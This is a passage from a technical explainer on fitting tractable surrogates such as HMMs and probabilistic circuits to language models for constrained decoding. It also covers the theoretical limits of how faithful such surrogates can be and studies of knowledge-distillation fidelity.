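For GeLaTo, Zhang and colleagues fitted an HMM with 4,096 states to GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, using 200,000 new samples of 32 tokens in each of 40 rounds. For a later system, Ctrl-G, they applied the method to Tulu 2, a model with seven billion parameters. They sampled five million texts from it and fitted an HMM with 32,768 states and about two billion parameters. A kind of text that Tulu 2 produces once in ten million samples still has about a 61% chance of being absent from those five million.

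The HMM is also fitted to samples from only one version of the network, prompted in one way. For Ctrl-G, all the samples came from a prompt that asked the model to continue a given text. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G while training a model by reinforcement learning. It fits the HMM to the initial model and uses it for every constraint throughout training, so the HMM may match the model less and less well as training changes the model.

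Large HMMs are also hard to fit, because the samples contain tokens but no hidden states. The standard method, expectation-maximisation, starts with random tables, calculates how likely each state is at each position, re-estimates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats. *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation* (Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck, 2022) found that HMMs fitted this way soon stopped improving as they got larger.

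Latent variable distillation uses a neural network to assign hidden states before the hidden Markov model is trained. To assign the state at position 30 of a 32-token text, the researchers gave the text to BERT, an older language model, and took its numerical representation of tokens 30 to 32. They grouped these representations into h clusters and used each text's cluster number as its hidden state. Texts with similar endings therefore get the same state, which is appropriate because the model uses the state to predict what comes next. After doing this for all 32 positions, the researchers could fit the model's probability tables by counting. For example, the probability of moving from state 5 to state 8 is the share of texts in state 5 that are in state 8 at the next position. They then refined the tables with expectation-maximisation.

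On Wikipedia text, HMMs fitted with this method kept improving as Liu and colleagues raised the number of states from 128 to 1,250. GeLaTo's HMMs were fitted with the same method. The method makes better use of the available states but doesn't change what an HMM can represent. Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that a standard HMM fitted to GPT-2 Large still barely reacted to changes in the preceding text.

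### Reweighting the next token

GeLaTo, Ctrl-G and a later system called TRACE all steer the language model by the multiplying and rescaling described earlier, which rests on Bayes' rule. Given that the finished text must satisfy α, the right probability for the next token is

f(x_t | x<t, α) ∝ f(x_t | x<t) · f(α | x≤t)

The second factor is the intractable sum, so the systems replace it with the HMM's g(α | x≤t).

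The HMM affects the choice of token most when the constraint is unlikely to be met by chance. Suppose that the language model gives "Honestly" a probability of 60% and "Perhaps" 40%, and that the constraint α forbids banned words in the two tokens that follow. If the two-state HMM is in its heated state with probability 0.9 after "Honestly" and 0.05 after "Perhaps", the chance of satisfying α is 78.5% after "Honestly" and 92.5% after "Perhaps". Multiplying the language model's probabilities by these chances and rescaling changes them only slightly, to 56% and 44%. If α instead required a banned word to appear, the chances would be 21.5% and 7.5%, and the rescaled probabilities would be 81% and 19%.

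Zhang and colleagues justify the substitution for GeLaTo with two assumptions. The first is that the HMM comes close to the language model on fluent, high-quality sentences. The second is that, for a given beginning, satisfying the constraint does not affect a sentence's fluency. The second assumption fails if the language model has already learned to follow the constraint, for example because its prompt contains the required keywords. Multiplying by g(α | x≤t) would then count the constraint twice, so GeLaTo instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token predictions, with a weight of 0.3 on the HMM.

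Some evidence suggests that a closer fit leads to better text. Zhang and colleagues saved the HMM at several points during its training and used each version to steer GPT-2 Large. As the HMM matched the language model's samples better, the steered sentences had more in common with human-written reference sentences. This is a fairly weak test because all the versions came from one training run.

### Turning a rule into an automaton

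GeLaTo could only require certain keywords to appear. Ctrl-G accepts any rule that its user can write as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states that processes a text one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues' example is the rule that the phrase "gets cold" must appear. It needs three states:

- A is the starting state.
- B means that the last token was "gets".
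- C means that the phrase has appeared.

In state A, the token "gets" moves the automaton to B, and any other token leaves it in A. In state B, "cold" moves it to C, another "gets" leaves it in B, and any other token returns it to A. Once in C, it stays there. The automaton accepts a text if it is in C when the text ends.

Ctrl-G runs the backward recursion over pairs made up of an HMM state z and an automaton state s. Let A_t(z, s) be the probability that the finished text is acceptable, given this pair after t tokens. Then

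A_t(z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) · Σ p(x | z′) · A_t₊₁(z′, s′)

The sums run over the new HMM state z′ and the next token x, and s′ is the automaton's state after x. At the end of the text, the value is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. Writing n tokens takes time on the order of n·m·h², where m is the number of arrows in the automaton. The banned-word example is a special case where the automaton has two states, "no banned word yet" and "banned word seen".

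Users can combine rules by combining their automata, but the number of states may multiply. Five automata with three states each can produce a combined automaton with up to 3⁵ = 243 states.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G and GPT-4, a much larger model, on inserting text into stories. The text had to include certain phrases and be a certain length, and human raters judged its quality without knowing these requirements. Ctrl-G met the requirements and scored above three out of five for quality in 82% of cases, compared with 14% for GPT-4.

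Ctrl-G satisfied the rules every time, but this is not evidence that the HMM matched the language model, because the HMM's fidelity affects only how natural the text is. The system gives a token zero probability if no acceptable text can follow it, and the automaton alone determines which tokens those are. If every non-zero value of g(α | x≤t) became 1, the system would only block forbidden tokens. It would follow the rules just as reliably, but it might write nonsense until the last moment and then add the required phrase.

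### Soft attributes

An automaton can't easily express a quality such as politeness. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, handle these qualities with a very simple classifier. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1, and the score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights:

p(s | x₁…xₙ) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(xₙ)

The banned-word rule gives banned words a weight of 0 and all other words a weight of 1. For toxicity, TRACE learns the weights from the scores of a more capable classifier. The recursion then replaces 1 − b(z′) with the average weight of the tokens that state z′ emits. The HMM does not have to be retrained for a new attribute, and TRACE adapted to the styles of 76 different characters in about three seconds each. Steering made generation about 10% slower.

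Weng and colleagues explain that TRACE makes its main approximation when it distills the language model into an HMM, and that the calculation is then exact for the HMM. The classifier is a second approximation. It scores text with a product of weights, which ignores word order, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same score. TRACE therefore computes the exact expected score from a simple classifier on text from a simple model, which may differ from the chance that the network's own text will be toxic.

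### Nested and complicated rules

A finite automaton has trouble with nesting. To check that a program closes its brackets in the right order, the automaton has to keep track of every open bracket. With two kinds of bracket, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, ways to have 30 open at once, and it needs a separate state for each.

*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) extends the method to pushdown automata, which store open brackets in a stack. Only the top of the stack affects the next step, so the paper's system, PASTA-G, can break the problem into smaller ones. It adds up the probabilities of every way to remove the top item after some number of tokens and empty the rest of the stack in the tokens that remain. It stores the results for short stretches of text and uses them to compute the results for longer ones. The total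 time is polynomial in the length of the text, and the method covers the grammars of many data formats and programming languages.

Scribner and colleagues checked the algorithm against a brute-force sum for bracket sequences of up to ten tokens, using random two-state HMMs, and the answers were identical. This shows that the calculation is right for those HMMs, but it doesn't test how well an HMM matches a language model on nested text. They also found that PASTA-G's memory use grew linearly with length while Ctrl-G's grew exponentially. Ctrl-G's memory use didn't have to grow that fast, because the comparison used only one kind of bracket. An automaton can check that by counting the open brackets, which takes about 50 states for 100 tokens. A practical obstacle is that language models often split text into tokens at different places than the grammar does.

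Some rules without nesting also need enormous deterministic automata. Checking whether the 20th token from the end is a keyword takes about a million states, because the text could end after any token. A nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once, needs only about 20. However, it may accept the same text by several routes, so adding up the routes could count some texts more than once.

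*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) solves this by sampling. Its system, NFA-LM, estimates g(α | x≤t) to within a chosen relative error ε, with a chosen level of confidence. In tests with ε set to 10%, Sun and Meel could calculate the exact HMM probabilities for 232 of the 500 problems, and the largest error on those was about 0.3%.

Their guarantee for whole texts is much weaker. It limits the total variation distance between NFA-LM's output and exact HMM-guided output to at most n·ε, where n is the number of tokens. At the settings they tested, with 64 tokens and an ε of 0.1, this limit is 6.4, which gives no information because the distance can never exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 0.05 would require an ε of about 0.0008 and roughly 16,000 times as much computation, because the running time grows with 1/ε². Sun and Meel also state that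 their guarantees don't cover the gap between the HMM and the language model.

Their experiments do show what a rough surrogate can contribute. They steered Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model, with an HMM of only 128 states and had another language model grade the results from 1 to 4:

| Method | Problems solved, out of 500 | Average quality of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking forbidden tokens (XGrammar) | 500 | 1.84 |
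| Exact HMM guidance (Ctrl-G) | 217 | 2.71 |
| Estimated HMM guidance (NFA-LM) | 500 | 2.48 |

In one example, XGrammar's output repeated the word "end" dozens of times before satisfying the rule near the length limit. Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's lead over NFA-LM to its exact probabilities. But NFA-LM's measured errors were tiny, and Ctrl-G mostly failed on the larger automata, so its average may come from easier problems.

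### Probabilistic circuits

The backward recursion is one example of a more general structure. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Probabilistic Circuits*, introduced a framework that covers HMMs and many other tractable models. A probabilistic circuit is a network of simple calculations, called nodes, that ends in a single probability. It has three kinds of node:

- An input node gives the probability of one variable's value, such as the token at position 7.
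- A product node multiplies the results of the nodes that feed into it.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of the results that feed into it, with weights that add up to 1.

The scope of a node is the set of variables it depends on, directly or through other nodes. A circuit is decomposable if the nodes feeding into each product node have no variables in common. It is smooth if the nodes feeding into each sum node have the same scope.

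These two properties make marginals easy to compute. A marginal is the probability of some variables' values when the others could be anything. In general it requires a sum over every combination of the unspecified values. In a decomposable circuit, the sum over a product splits into separate sums:

Σ_a Σ_b u(a) · v(b) = ( Σ_a u(a) ) · ( Σ_b v(b) )

Smoothness does the same job for weighted averages:

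Σ_x [ w₁ · u(x) + w₂ · v(x) ] = w₁ · Σ_x u(x) + w₂ · Σ_x v(x)

The summation can therefore move down through the circuit to the input nodes, where it runs over the distribution of a single variable and equals 1. To compute a marginal, a program sets the input nodes of all the unspecified variables to 1 and evaluates the circuit once.

The shortcut gives wrong answers if either property is missing. Without decomposability, a product node could multiply u(a) by v(a), where a is a coin flip and both functions equal ½ for heads and for tails. The true sum over a is ¼ + ¼ = ½, but the shortcut gives 1 × 1 = 1. Without smoothness, a sum node could give equal weight to u(a) and u(a)·v(b), where b is another coin flip. The true sum is 1.5, because the first part is counted once for each value of b, but the shortcut gives 1. According to *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017), any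 circuit can be made smooth with modest overhead, but decomposability is hard to enforce.

Turning each step of an HMM's backward recursion into a layer of nodes gives a circuit. For each possible new state, a product node multiplies the probability of the next token by the result for the rest of the text. For each current state, a sum node averages these products, weighted by the transition probabilities. The circuit is decomposable because the next token and the rest of the text are different variables. It is smooth because the products that each sum node averages all cover the same remaining positions.

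The calm and heated example shows how the single pass works. Setting the input nodes for the first token to 1 gives the chance that the second token is a banned word, whatever the first one is. The second token is banned with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029 if the first state was calm, and 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.143 if it was heated. If the state before the first token was calm, the chance that the second token is banned is therefore 0.9 × 0.029 + 0.1 × 0.143 = 0.040. The first token is banned with probability 0.029, and both are banned with probability 0.003. The chance of at least one banned word is 0.029 + 0.040 − 0.003 = 0.066, which matches the 6.6% found earlier.

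Sidheekh and Natarajan note that smoothness and decomposability don't make it easy to find the most probable combination of values. For that, circuits usually also need determinism, which means that at most one of the nodes feeding into a sum node is non-zero for any given input. HMMs generally lack it, since several paths through the hidden states can produce the same text.

In *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits*, Grivas, Loconte and colleagues (2025) use circuits of different shapes to predict several bytes of text at once. In their example, a user asks for a capital of South Africa, and "Cape Town" and "Pretoria" are equally likely answers. A single product node treats the bytes as independent, so it may produce "Cretoria". A sum node above several product nodes can represent the two answers separately, and an HMM or a tree-shaped circuit can represent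 more complicated dependencies. A neural network computes new circuit weights for each context, so the circuit only has to model the next few bytes.

### Checking the surrogate against the network

Grivas and colleagues also avoid relying on the circuit's accuracy. In speculative decoding, the circuit drafts up to 16 bytes and the language model checks them all at once, accepting or rejecting them by a fixed rule. The final text is identical to what the language model would have written alone if it always picks its most probable byte, and follows the same distribution if it samples. A poor surrogate therefore only makes generation slower. With this method, a byte-level model called EvaByte generated text about five times as fast as it did one byte at a time. The share of drafted bytes that the language model accepts also measures how closely the two models agree during generation.

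This check works because the language model can quickly calculate the probability of any particular text. The surrogate's estimate of a future event can't be checked in the same way, because it covers all possible continuations. Sequential Monte Carlo partly solves this problem. It extends many unfinished texts in parallel, using a surrogate to choose promising tokens, and weights each text to correct for the difference between the surrogate's choices and the language model's probabilities. It copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) builds these surrogates from automata, with or without an HMM, and its method needs far fewer parallel texts than methods that only block forbidden tokens.

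With enough sampled texts, the reweighted results approach the language model's true distribution under the constraint, even if the surrogate is inaccurate. But nobody knows in advance how many texts are enough. If the surrogate gives almost no probability to something the language model often writes, a sample of ordinary size may contain no examples of it to reweight.

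## What theory says about tractability and fidelity

The restrictions that make surrogates tractable, such as an HMM's hidden state and a tree's limited number of leaves, also limit how closely the surrogates can match a network. Theorists have worked out some of these limits exactly, often with proofs of only a few lines.

### How much of the past fits in a hidden state

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one part of a text reveals about another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the second half of a text repeats a random string of 20 bits from the first half, the two halves share 20 bits of mutual information.

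Let X be the tokens so far, Y the tokens still to come, and Z the hidden state between them. In an HMM with h states, X can affect Y only through Z. Yidou-Weng and colleagues use this to prove that

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ h

Here I is mutual information, and H(Z) is the entropy of the state, its uncertainty in bits. The first step holds because information can be lost, but not gained, on its way through Z. The second holds because Z can't contain more information about X than its own entropy. The third holds because the entropy of h states is greatest when all are equally likely, at log₂ h bits.

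An HMM with 1,024 states can carry at most 10 bits from past to future, one with 16,384 states at most 14, and Ctrl-G's HMM, with 32,768 states, at most 15. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits if all tokens are equally likely, so even Ctrl-G's HMM can't reliably carry one arbitrary token forward.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) needs at least 2²⁰ states, about a million, to repeat a random 20-bit string exactly. With h states, its average chance of copying the string correctly is at most h/2²⁰, which is about 0.1% for 1,024 states. The bound holds because the probabilities of the 2²⁰ possible continuations from any one hidden state sum to 1, so the probabilities of a correct copy, added up over all the strings, total at most h.

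*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves the same limit for neural networks with a fixed-size memory. It also constructs a two-layer transformer that copies random strings with very few errors. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at the original text instead of relying on a summary, so the size of this one grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

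Perplexity can hide this failure. A 1,024-state HMM could store the first ten bits of the string and guess the other ten. Its perplexity on the copy would be about 1.41, compared with 1 for a perfect copier, but it would get the whole string right only once in 1,024 attempts. Similarly, Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba models, which have a fixed-size memory, had lower perplexity on a large text collection than Pythia transformers of similar size, but were much worse at finding a number in a phone book included in the prompt. Limited memory may not explain this result, since a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens.

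The information bound holds however the HMM's state is inferred. LTLA, a system by Yidou-Weng and colleagues, estimates the hidden state from the language model's representation of the text, then uses an HMM to predict what follows. Using the language model can make the information in the state more useful, but a 1,024-state HMM still can't carry more than ten bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of states and quadruples the table of transition probabilities. For 20 bits, the table would have about 1.1 trillion entries. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tried a compressed table, which allowed 16,384 states with about the same amount of computation as an ordinary HMM with 1,024 states. The larger HMM did not predict text significantly better, so extra capacity doesn't guarantee a closer fit.

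We also can't tell from the bound how many bits a particular query needs. The chance of an insult may depend mostly on how heated a conversation is, which a few states could represent. But whether a model will repeat a password from its prompt depends on the exact characters, and an HMM has too few states to record them.

### Parity and copying

Decision trees have a similar limit, but on different functions. The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. If a tree tests one bit at each split and has a depth below n, every path leaves at least one bit untested. Flipping an untested bit changes the parity but not the leaf, so exactly half the inputs at each leaf have parity 1, and either label is right for half of them. The tree's fidelity over all inputs is therefore exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

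A perfect tree has to test all n bits on every path. *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) notes that a leaf at depth d covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ inputs. A leaf at depth n therefore covers only one, so the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits. A tree with half as many leaves, all at depth 19, would still be right on only 50% of inputs.

For the same job, an automaton needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It reads the bits in order and switches state whenever it reads a one.

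Trees can represent copying more compactly than an HMM can. Each bit of the copy equals one earlier bit, so a tree with two leaves can predict it perfectly, and 20 such trees reproduce the whole string. The HMM needs a million states. Neither kind of surrogate is better in general, because the size needed depends on how well its structure fits the function. Allowing the right kind of split can also make a tree smaller. A tree that could split on the parity of all the bits would need only two leaves to compute parity, but its builders would have to know that parity mattered.

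A more general limit applies to every kind of surrogate. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a surrogate g matches f on every input, they are the same function and have the same complexity. Any less complex surrogate must therefore differ from f on at least one input. The argument doesn't establish how many inputs they differ on, or whether those inputs matter. A function with low complexity in this sense can also need a very large decision tree, as parity does.

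### No free lunch for local surrogates

A local surrogate avoids some of these difficulties by matching f only near one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that LIME and seven other popular explanation methods all fit local surrogates, but use different neighbourhoods and measures of error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem about how well such surrogates match f outside those neighbourhoods.

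Let G be the class of permitted surrogates and ℓ(f, g, x) the loss, or error, of g on input x. The distance from f to the class is

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

This is the worst error of the surrogate whose worst error is smallest. It is zero if G contains f itself.

Now suppose that a surrogate g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood of x₀. The theorem says that x₀ has another neighbourhood in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G). The proof has three steps:

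1. Find the input x_adv on which g* has its largest loss.
2. Take the straight line from x₀ to x_adv as the new neighbourhood. Since it contains x_adv, the largest loss on it equals the largest loss of g* anywhere.
3. By definition, no surrogate in G has a largest loss below d(f, G), so g* doesn't either.

The earlier AND example illustrates the theorem. For any linear g, g(0,0) + g(1,1) equals g(0,1) + g(1,0). For AND, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. The absolute errors on the four inputs must add up to at least this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. If the loss is the absolute error, d(f, G) is 0.25. The surrogate g = x₁ + x₂ − 1 is exact when at most one part is missing. When both are missing, it outputs −1 instead of 0, an error of 1, which is four times the minimum.

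The theorem guarantees a large maximum loss but not a large average loss, so the bad neighbourhood might contain one bad input among many good ones. The line might also run through inputs that never occur in practice. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find x_adv, but an attacker may be able to search for it. It also doesn't imply that all surrogates are equally good, since one can have a lower loss than another on every input.

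If G can represent f, the distance is zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect error, but a particular method may still fail to recover f. When Han and colleagues used LIME to explain a linear regression on numerical data, it returned each weight multiplied by the input's value instead of the weight itself, because LIME only compares features that are present with features set to zero.

They also tested explanations of a neural network that predicts life expectancy, and the best methods depended on how the inputs were changed. LIME and four other methods did best when features were set to zero, while two methods based on the network's local slopes did best when random noise was added.

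### Queries that are easy on a surrogate and hard on a network

Complexity theory explains why people want a surrogate. A standard reference point is SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Counting the settings that make a formula true is #P-complete, and researchers believe this is even harder.

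Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare classifiers whose features and outputs are all yes or no. For a bank's loan model, their four queries would be:

- **Smallest change:** Can changing at most k features reverse the decision?
- **Checking a reason:** Do these particular features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are?
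- **Smallest reason:** Do any k or fewer features guarantee it?
- **Counting:** With some features fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval?

| Query | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
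| Counting | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one, and researchers believe that a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder.

A program can find the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's decision. It ranks the features by how far each would move the score towards the opposite decision, then changes them in that order until the decision flips. For a tree, it can count the approved inputs by adding up the number that reach each "approve" leaf. Neither shortcut works for a network, because a network can encode any logical formula. For example, a single unit that outputs max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes the AND of n bits. Counting the inputs that a network approves can therefore mean counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula.

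Trees and linear classifiers each have one hard query in the table. For trees, it is finding the smallest reason, which is hard even when a person could read the tree. For linear classifiers, it is counting, but Barceló and colleagues show that a program can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this efficiently for networks.

Shapley values are a popular way to divide a model's output among its features, by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), computing them is #P-complete for a single neural network but takes polynomial time for a collection of trees if the number of trees is fixed. Tractability also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives polynomial-time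 algorithms for some versions of Shapley values on trees, linear regression and weighted automata when the inputs come from a hidden Markov model.

These are worst-case results for exact answers. A particular network may be much easier to analyse than the hardest network of the same size.

### Why the future of a text is hard to compute

Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that no general method can efficiently compute the sum over a language model's possible continuations unless #P-complete problems can also be solved efficiently.

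They start with any logical formula with m variables and construct a language model for it. The model writes m random bits, which stand for true or false settings of the variables, and then checks the formula. If the settings make the formula true, the text ends immediately. Otherwise, the model writes one more token before ending. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, but

P( the text ends right after the m bits ) = (number of settings that make the formula true) / 2ᵐ

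Anyone who could compute this probability exactly could count the formula's solutions. The event is simple, since a small automaton can check the length of a text. The difficulty comes from the language model, whose next token can depend on everything written so far. For a model with a limited number of states, the backward recursion computes the probability quickly. At the other extreme, *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers a model that samples every token independently. The probability that a text ends in "love" can then be computed immediately, but such a model represents language poorly.

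Sampling doesn't avoid this difficulty for rare events, because in Pachet and Roy's construction, reliably distinguishing a tiny probability from zero would solve SAT. But the proof uses an artificial language model, so it doesn't show that questions about real models are equally hard.

Checking a surrogate against its network can also be hard. Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and update an internal state. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network and a probabilistic automaton, which is equivalent to an HMM, give every text the same probability. This result depends on networks that store numbers with unlimited precision. The problem is solvable for texts of limited length, but even approximating the largest difference in probability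 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as SAT. The NP-hardness result also applies to networks with finite precision.

### The limits of tractable surrogates

*The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption slightly weaker than P ≠ NP, some functions whose marginals are easy to compute have no small probabilistic circuit.

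The counterexample is a function that outputs 1 if its input satisfies a list of parity rules, such as "an odd number of these four bits are ones". Each independent rule halves the number of solutions. With 20 bits and six independent rules that don't contradict each other, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 solutions. A program can find the number of independent rules by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Fixing some of the bits simplifies the rules, so every marginal is easy to compute.

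A small circuit would make another query easy, the function's total over all inputs with exactly k ones. Replacing each 1 with a symbol t and evaluating the circuit gives a polynomial whose coefficient of tᵏ is that total. But Broadrick and colleagues prove that this query is #P-hard for their function, so an efficient way to build small circuits for it would make #P-complete problems easy.

The result does not rule out better surrogates. Circuits support some queries that users may not need, and a model that doesn't support them might represent more functions at the same size while keeping marginals easy to compute.

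Even an approximate surrogate can be hard to find. In *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, Leland and Choi (2025) prove that finding an approximation with tractable marginals is NP-hard for some distributions, for any allowed total variation distance below 1/4. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

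Their proof reduces SAT to approximating a marginal. They add a bit Y to a logical formula's variables and define a uniform distribution over the formula's solutions, each with Y = 1, plus one dummy outcome with Y = 0. If the formula has no solutions, the probability that Y = 1 is zero. If it has at least one, the probability is at least 1/2. A model that approximates the distribution to within 1/4 would give Y = 1 a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second, so computing that marginal would solve SAT. The result covers any model with tractable marginals, not just circuits, but it doesn't rule out a good surrogate for a particular language model.

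Leland and Choi also show that a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee small relative errors. If the distance is 0.01, an event with a probability of 0.5% under f could have a probability of zero under g. Distillation usually minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, which limits the total variation distance:

total variation ≤ √( D(f ‖ g) / 2 ), using natural logarithms

For this formula to guarantee a distance of at most 0.01, the divergence must be at most 0.0002. For texts of 32 tokens, this means the perplexity of g on f's text must be within about 0.0006% of f's own. Even with a fit this close, an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under f could be a billion times rarer under g.

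Circuits usually need determinism to find the most probable combination, but it can make them much larger. Leland and Choi describe distributions over an n × n grid of bits that an ordinary decomposable circuit of size about n² can represent. A deterministic circuit needs a size exponential in n even to approximate these distributions to within a total variation distance of roughly 1/16.

The table compares the main families of surrogates. Unlike the others, replacement models keep much of the original network and don't make probability queries tractable.

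| Surrogate | Queries made easy | Source of infidelity | Cost of reducing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear model, as in LIME | Smallest change; checking a reason; smallest reason | No interactions between features; fits only one neighbourhood | Terms for interactions, up to 2ⁿ for n features |
| Decision tree | Smallest change; checking a reason; counting | One constant answer per leaf; limited depth | Up to twice as many leaves for each extra level |
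| HMM | Probability of future events that a small automaton can check | At most log₂ h bits pass from past to future | Twice the states and four times the transition table for each extra bit |
| HMM with a neural encoder | Same as for an HMM | Same limit, though the network can select more useful bits | Same as for an HMM, plus training the encoder |
| Smooth, decomposable circuit | Marginals; totals over inputs with exactly k ones | Too few nodes to represent all the dependencies in f | A larger circuit; no efficient method works for every distribution unless P = NP |
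| Circuit that is also deterministic | The same, plus the most probable combination | Fewer distributions representable at a given size | Sometimes an exponentially larger circuit |
| Replacement model | Tracing contributions to one output | Sparse parts imitate the network's own parts imperfectly | More parts to read, or corrections that hold for only one prompt |

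## Agreement measured on familiar inputs

The limits in the previous section come from restrictions on the surrogate, but a surrogate without those restrictions can also fall short. Distillation researchers call the original model the teacher and the surrogate the student. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a student could in principle have copied its teacher perfectly by ending up with the same settings.

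Distillation worked on an easy task. The researchers trained a small network, the teacher, on 200 images of handwritten digits. They then trained a student network with the same architecture to imitate it, using 60,000 digit images and up to 700,000 images of other handwritten characters. With enough images, the student and teacher gave the same label to more than 99% of test images. The researchers then tried ResNet-56, an image network with 56 layers, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Agreement on the test photographs stayed below 80%, even when they added 50,000 synthetic images to the student's training data.

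This could not be seen from the students' accuracy. With little fitting data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is only possible if it fails to copy the teacher. More fitting data made it more faithful to the teacher but less accurate.

Raw agreement is also hard to interpret because it depends on the models' accuracy. Suppose three unrelated models have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, because the second is more accurate than the first. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues compared a teacher's student with a control student distilled from a different teacher. The control often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did, so much of the agreement came from all the models being right.

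### Why the students fell short

One possible cause is identifiability, meaning that the fitting data may not distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one, as in the earlier toy example where two features were always equal. Stanton and colleagues tested this by distorting the images in various ways to make the data more diverse. With a teacher made of five ResNet-56 networks, the best method gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for simple cropping and flipping. Fitting the student to photographs the teacher had never seen raised agreement slightly, but it still peaked at about 85%. The choice of data therefore doesn't explain most of the gap.

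The larger cause was that the fitting procedure failed to find the best student. Students disagreed with their teachers even on the fitting data. For ResNet-20, a smaller network, agreement on that data was 79% after 300 passes through it and only 83% after 5,000.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student's settings partway between random values and the teacher's final values. A student that started a quarter of the way to the teacher still matched it poorly, but one that started 37.5% of the way there reached nearly 100% agreement. So a faithful student existed, but the usual method couldn't find it from a random start.

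More varied data specifies the teacher's behaviour more precisely but is harder to fit, so fixing one cause of disagreement can make the other worse. The heaviest distortions cut agreement on the fitting data to 60% for a student with the same architecture as its teacher, but led to better agreement on test photographs than some milder distortions did.

Only some of the simpler surrogates are hard to optimize. Least squares finds the best linear model directly, so a linear surrogate is limited only by its form and its data. HMMs have no comparable method, so large ones stopped improving until researchers found a better way to assign their hidden states.

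### Fidelity and performance

Later studies disagree about whether closer imitation makes a student perform better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) gave students varying amounts of the teacher's training data and compared them with identical networks trained on the correct labels. Distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61% with 10% of the CIFAR-100 data, but added only two percentage points with all of it. The students that gained the most accuracy also gained the most agreement with the teacher, though agreement never reached 100%.

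Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement goes along with closer imitation, which revises Stanton and colleagues' view. However, a student that gets more answers right will agree more often with an accurate teacher, whatever the reason it improved. The control student in the earlier study was meant to remove this effect. A comparison with networks trained on labels doesn't remove it.

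The link between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher is weaker in language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled models with up to 14 billion parameters into smaller ones and tested them on 19 tasks. Fourteen of the tasks had definite answers to compare. On 12 of these, performance and agreement had no statistically significant correlation. On the other two, both arithmetic, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.37, so better students tended to agree less with their teachers. Size may explain part of this, since larger students agreed less with their teachers after distillation.

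Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much the students' written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's wording. They found no significant correlation between this overlap and performance on any of the six sets of mathematical problems. Overlap in wording is a weak test of whether two models reason alike, because models can express the same steps in different words, and the written steps may not match either model's internal computation.

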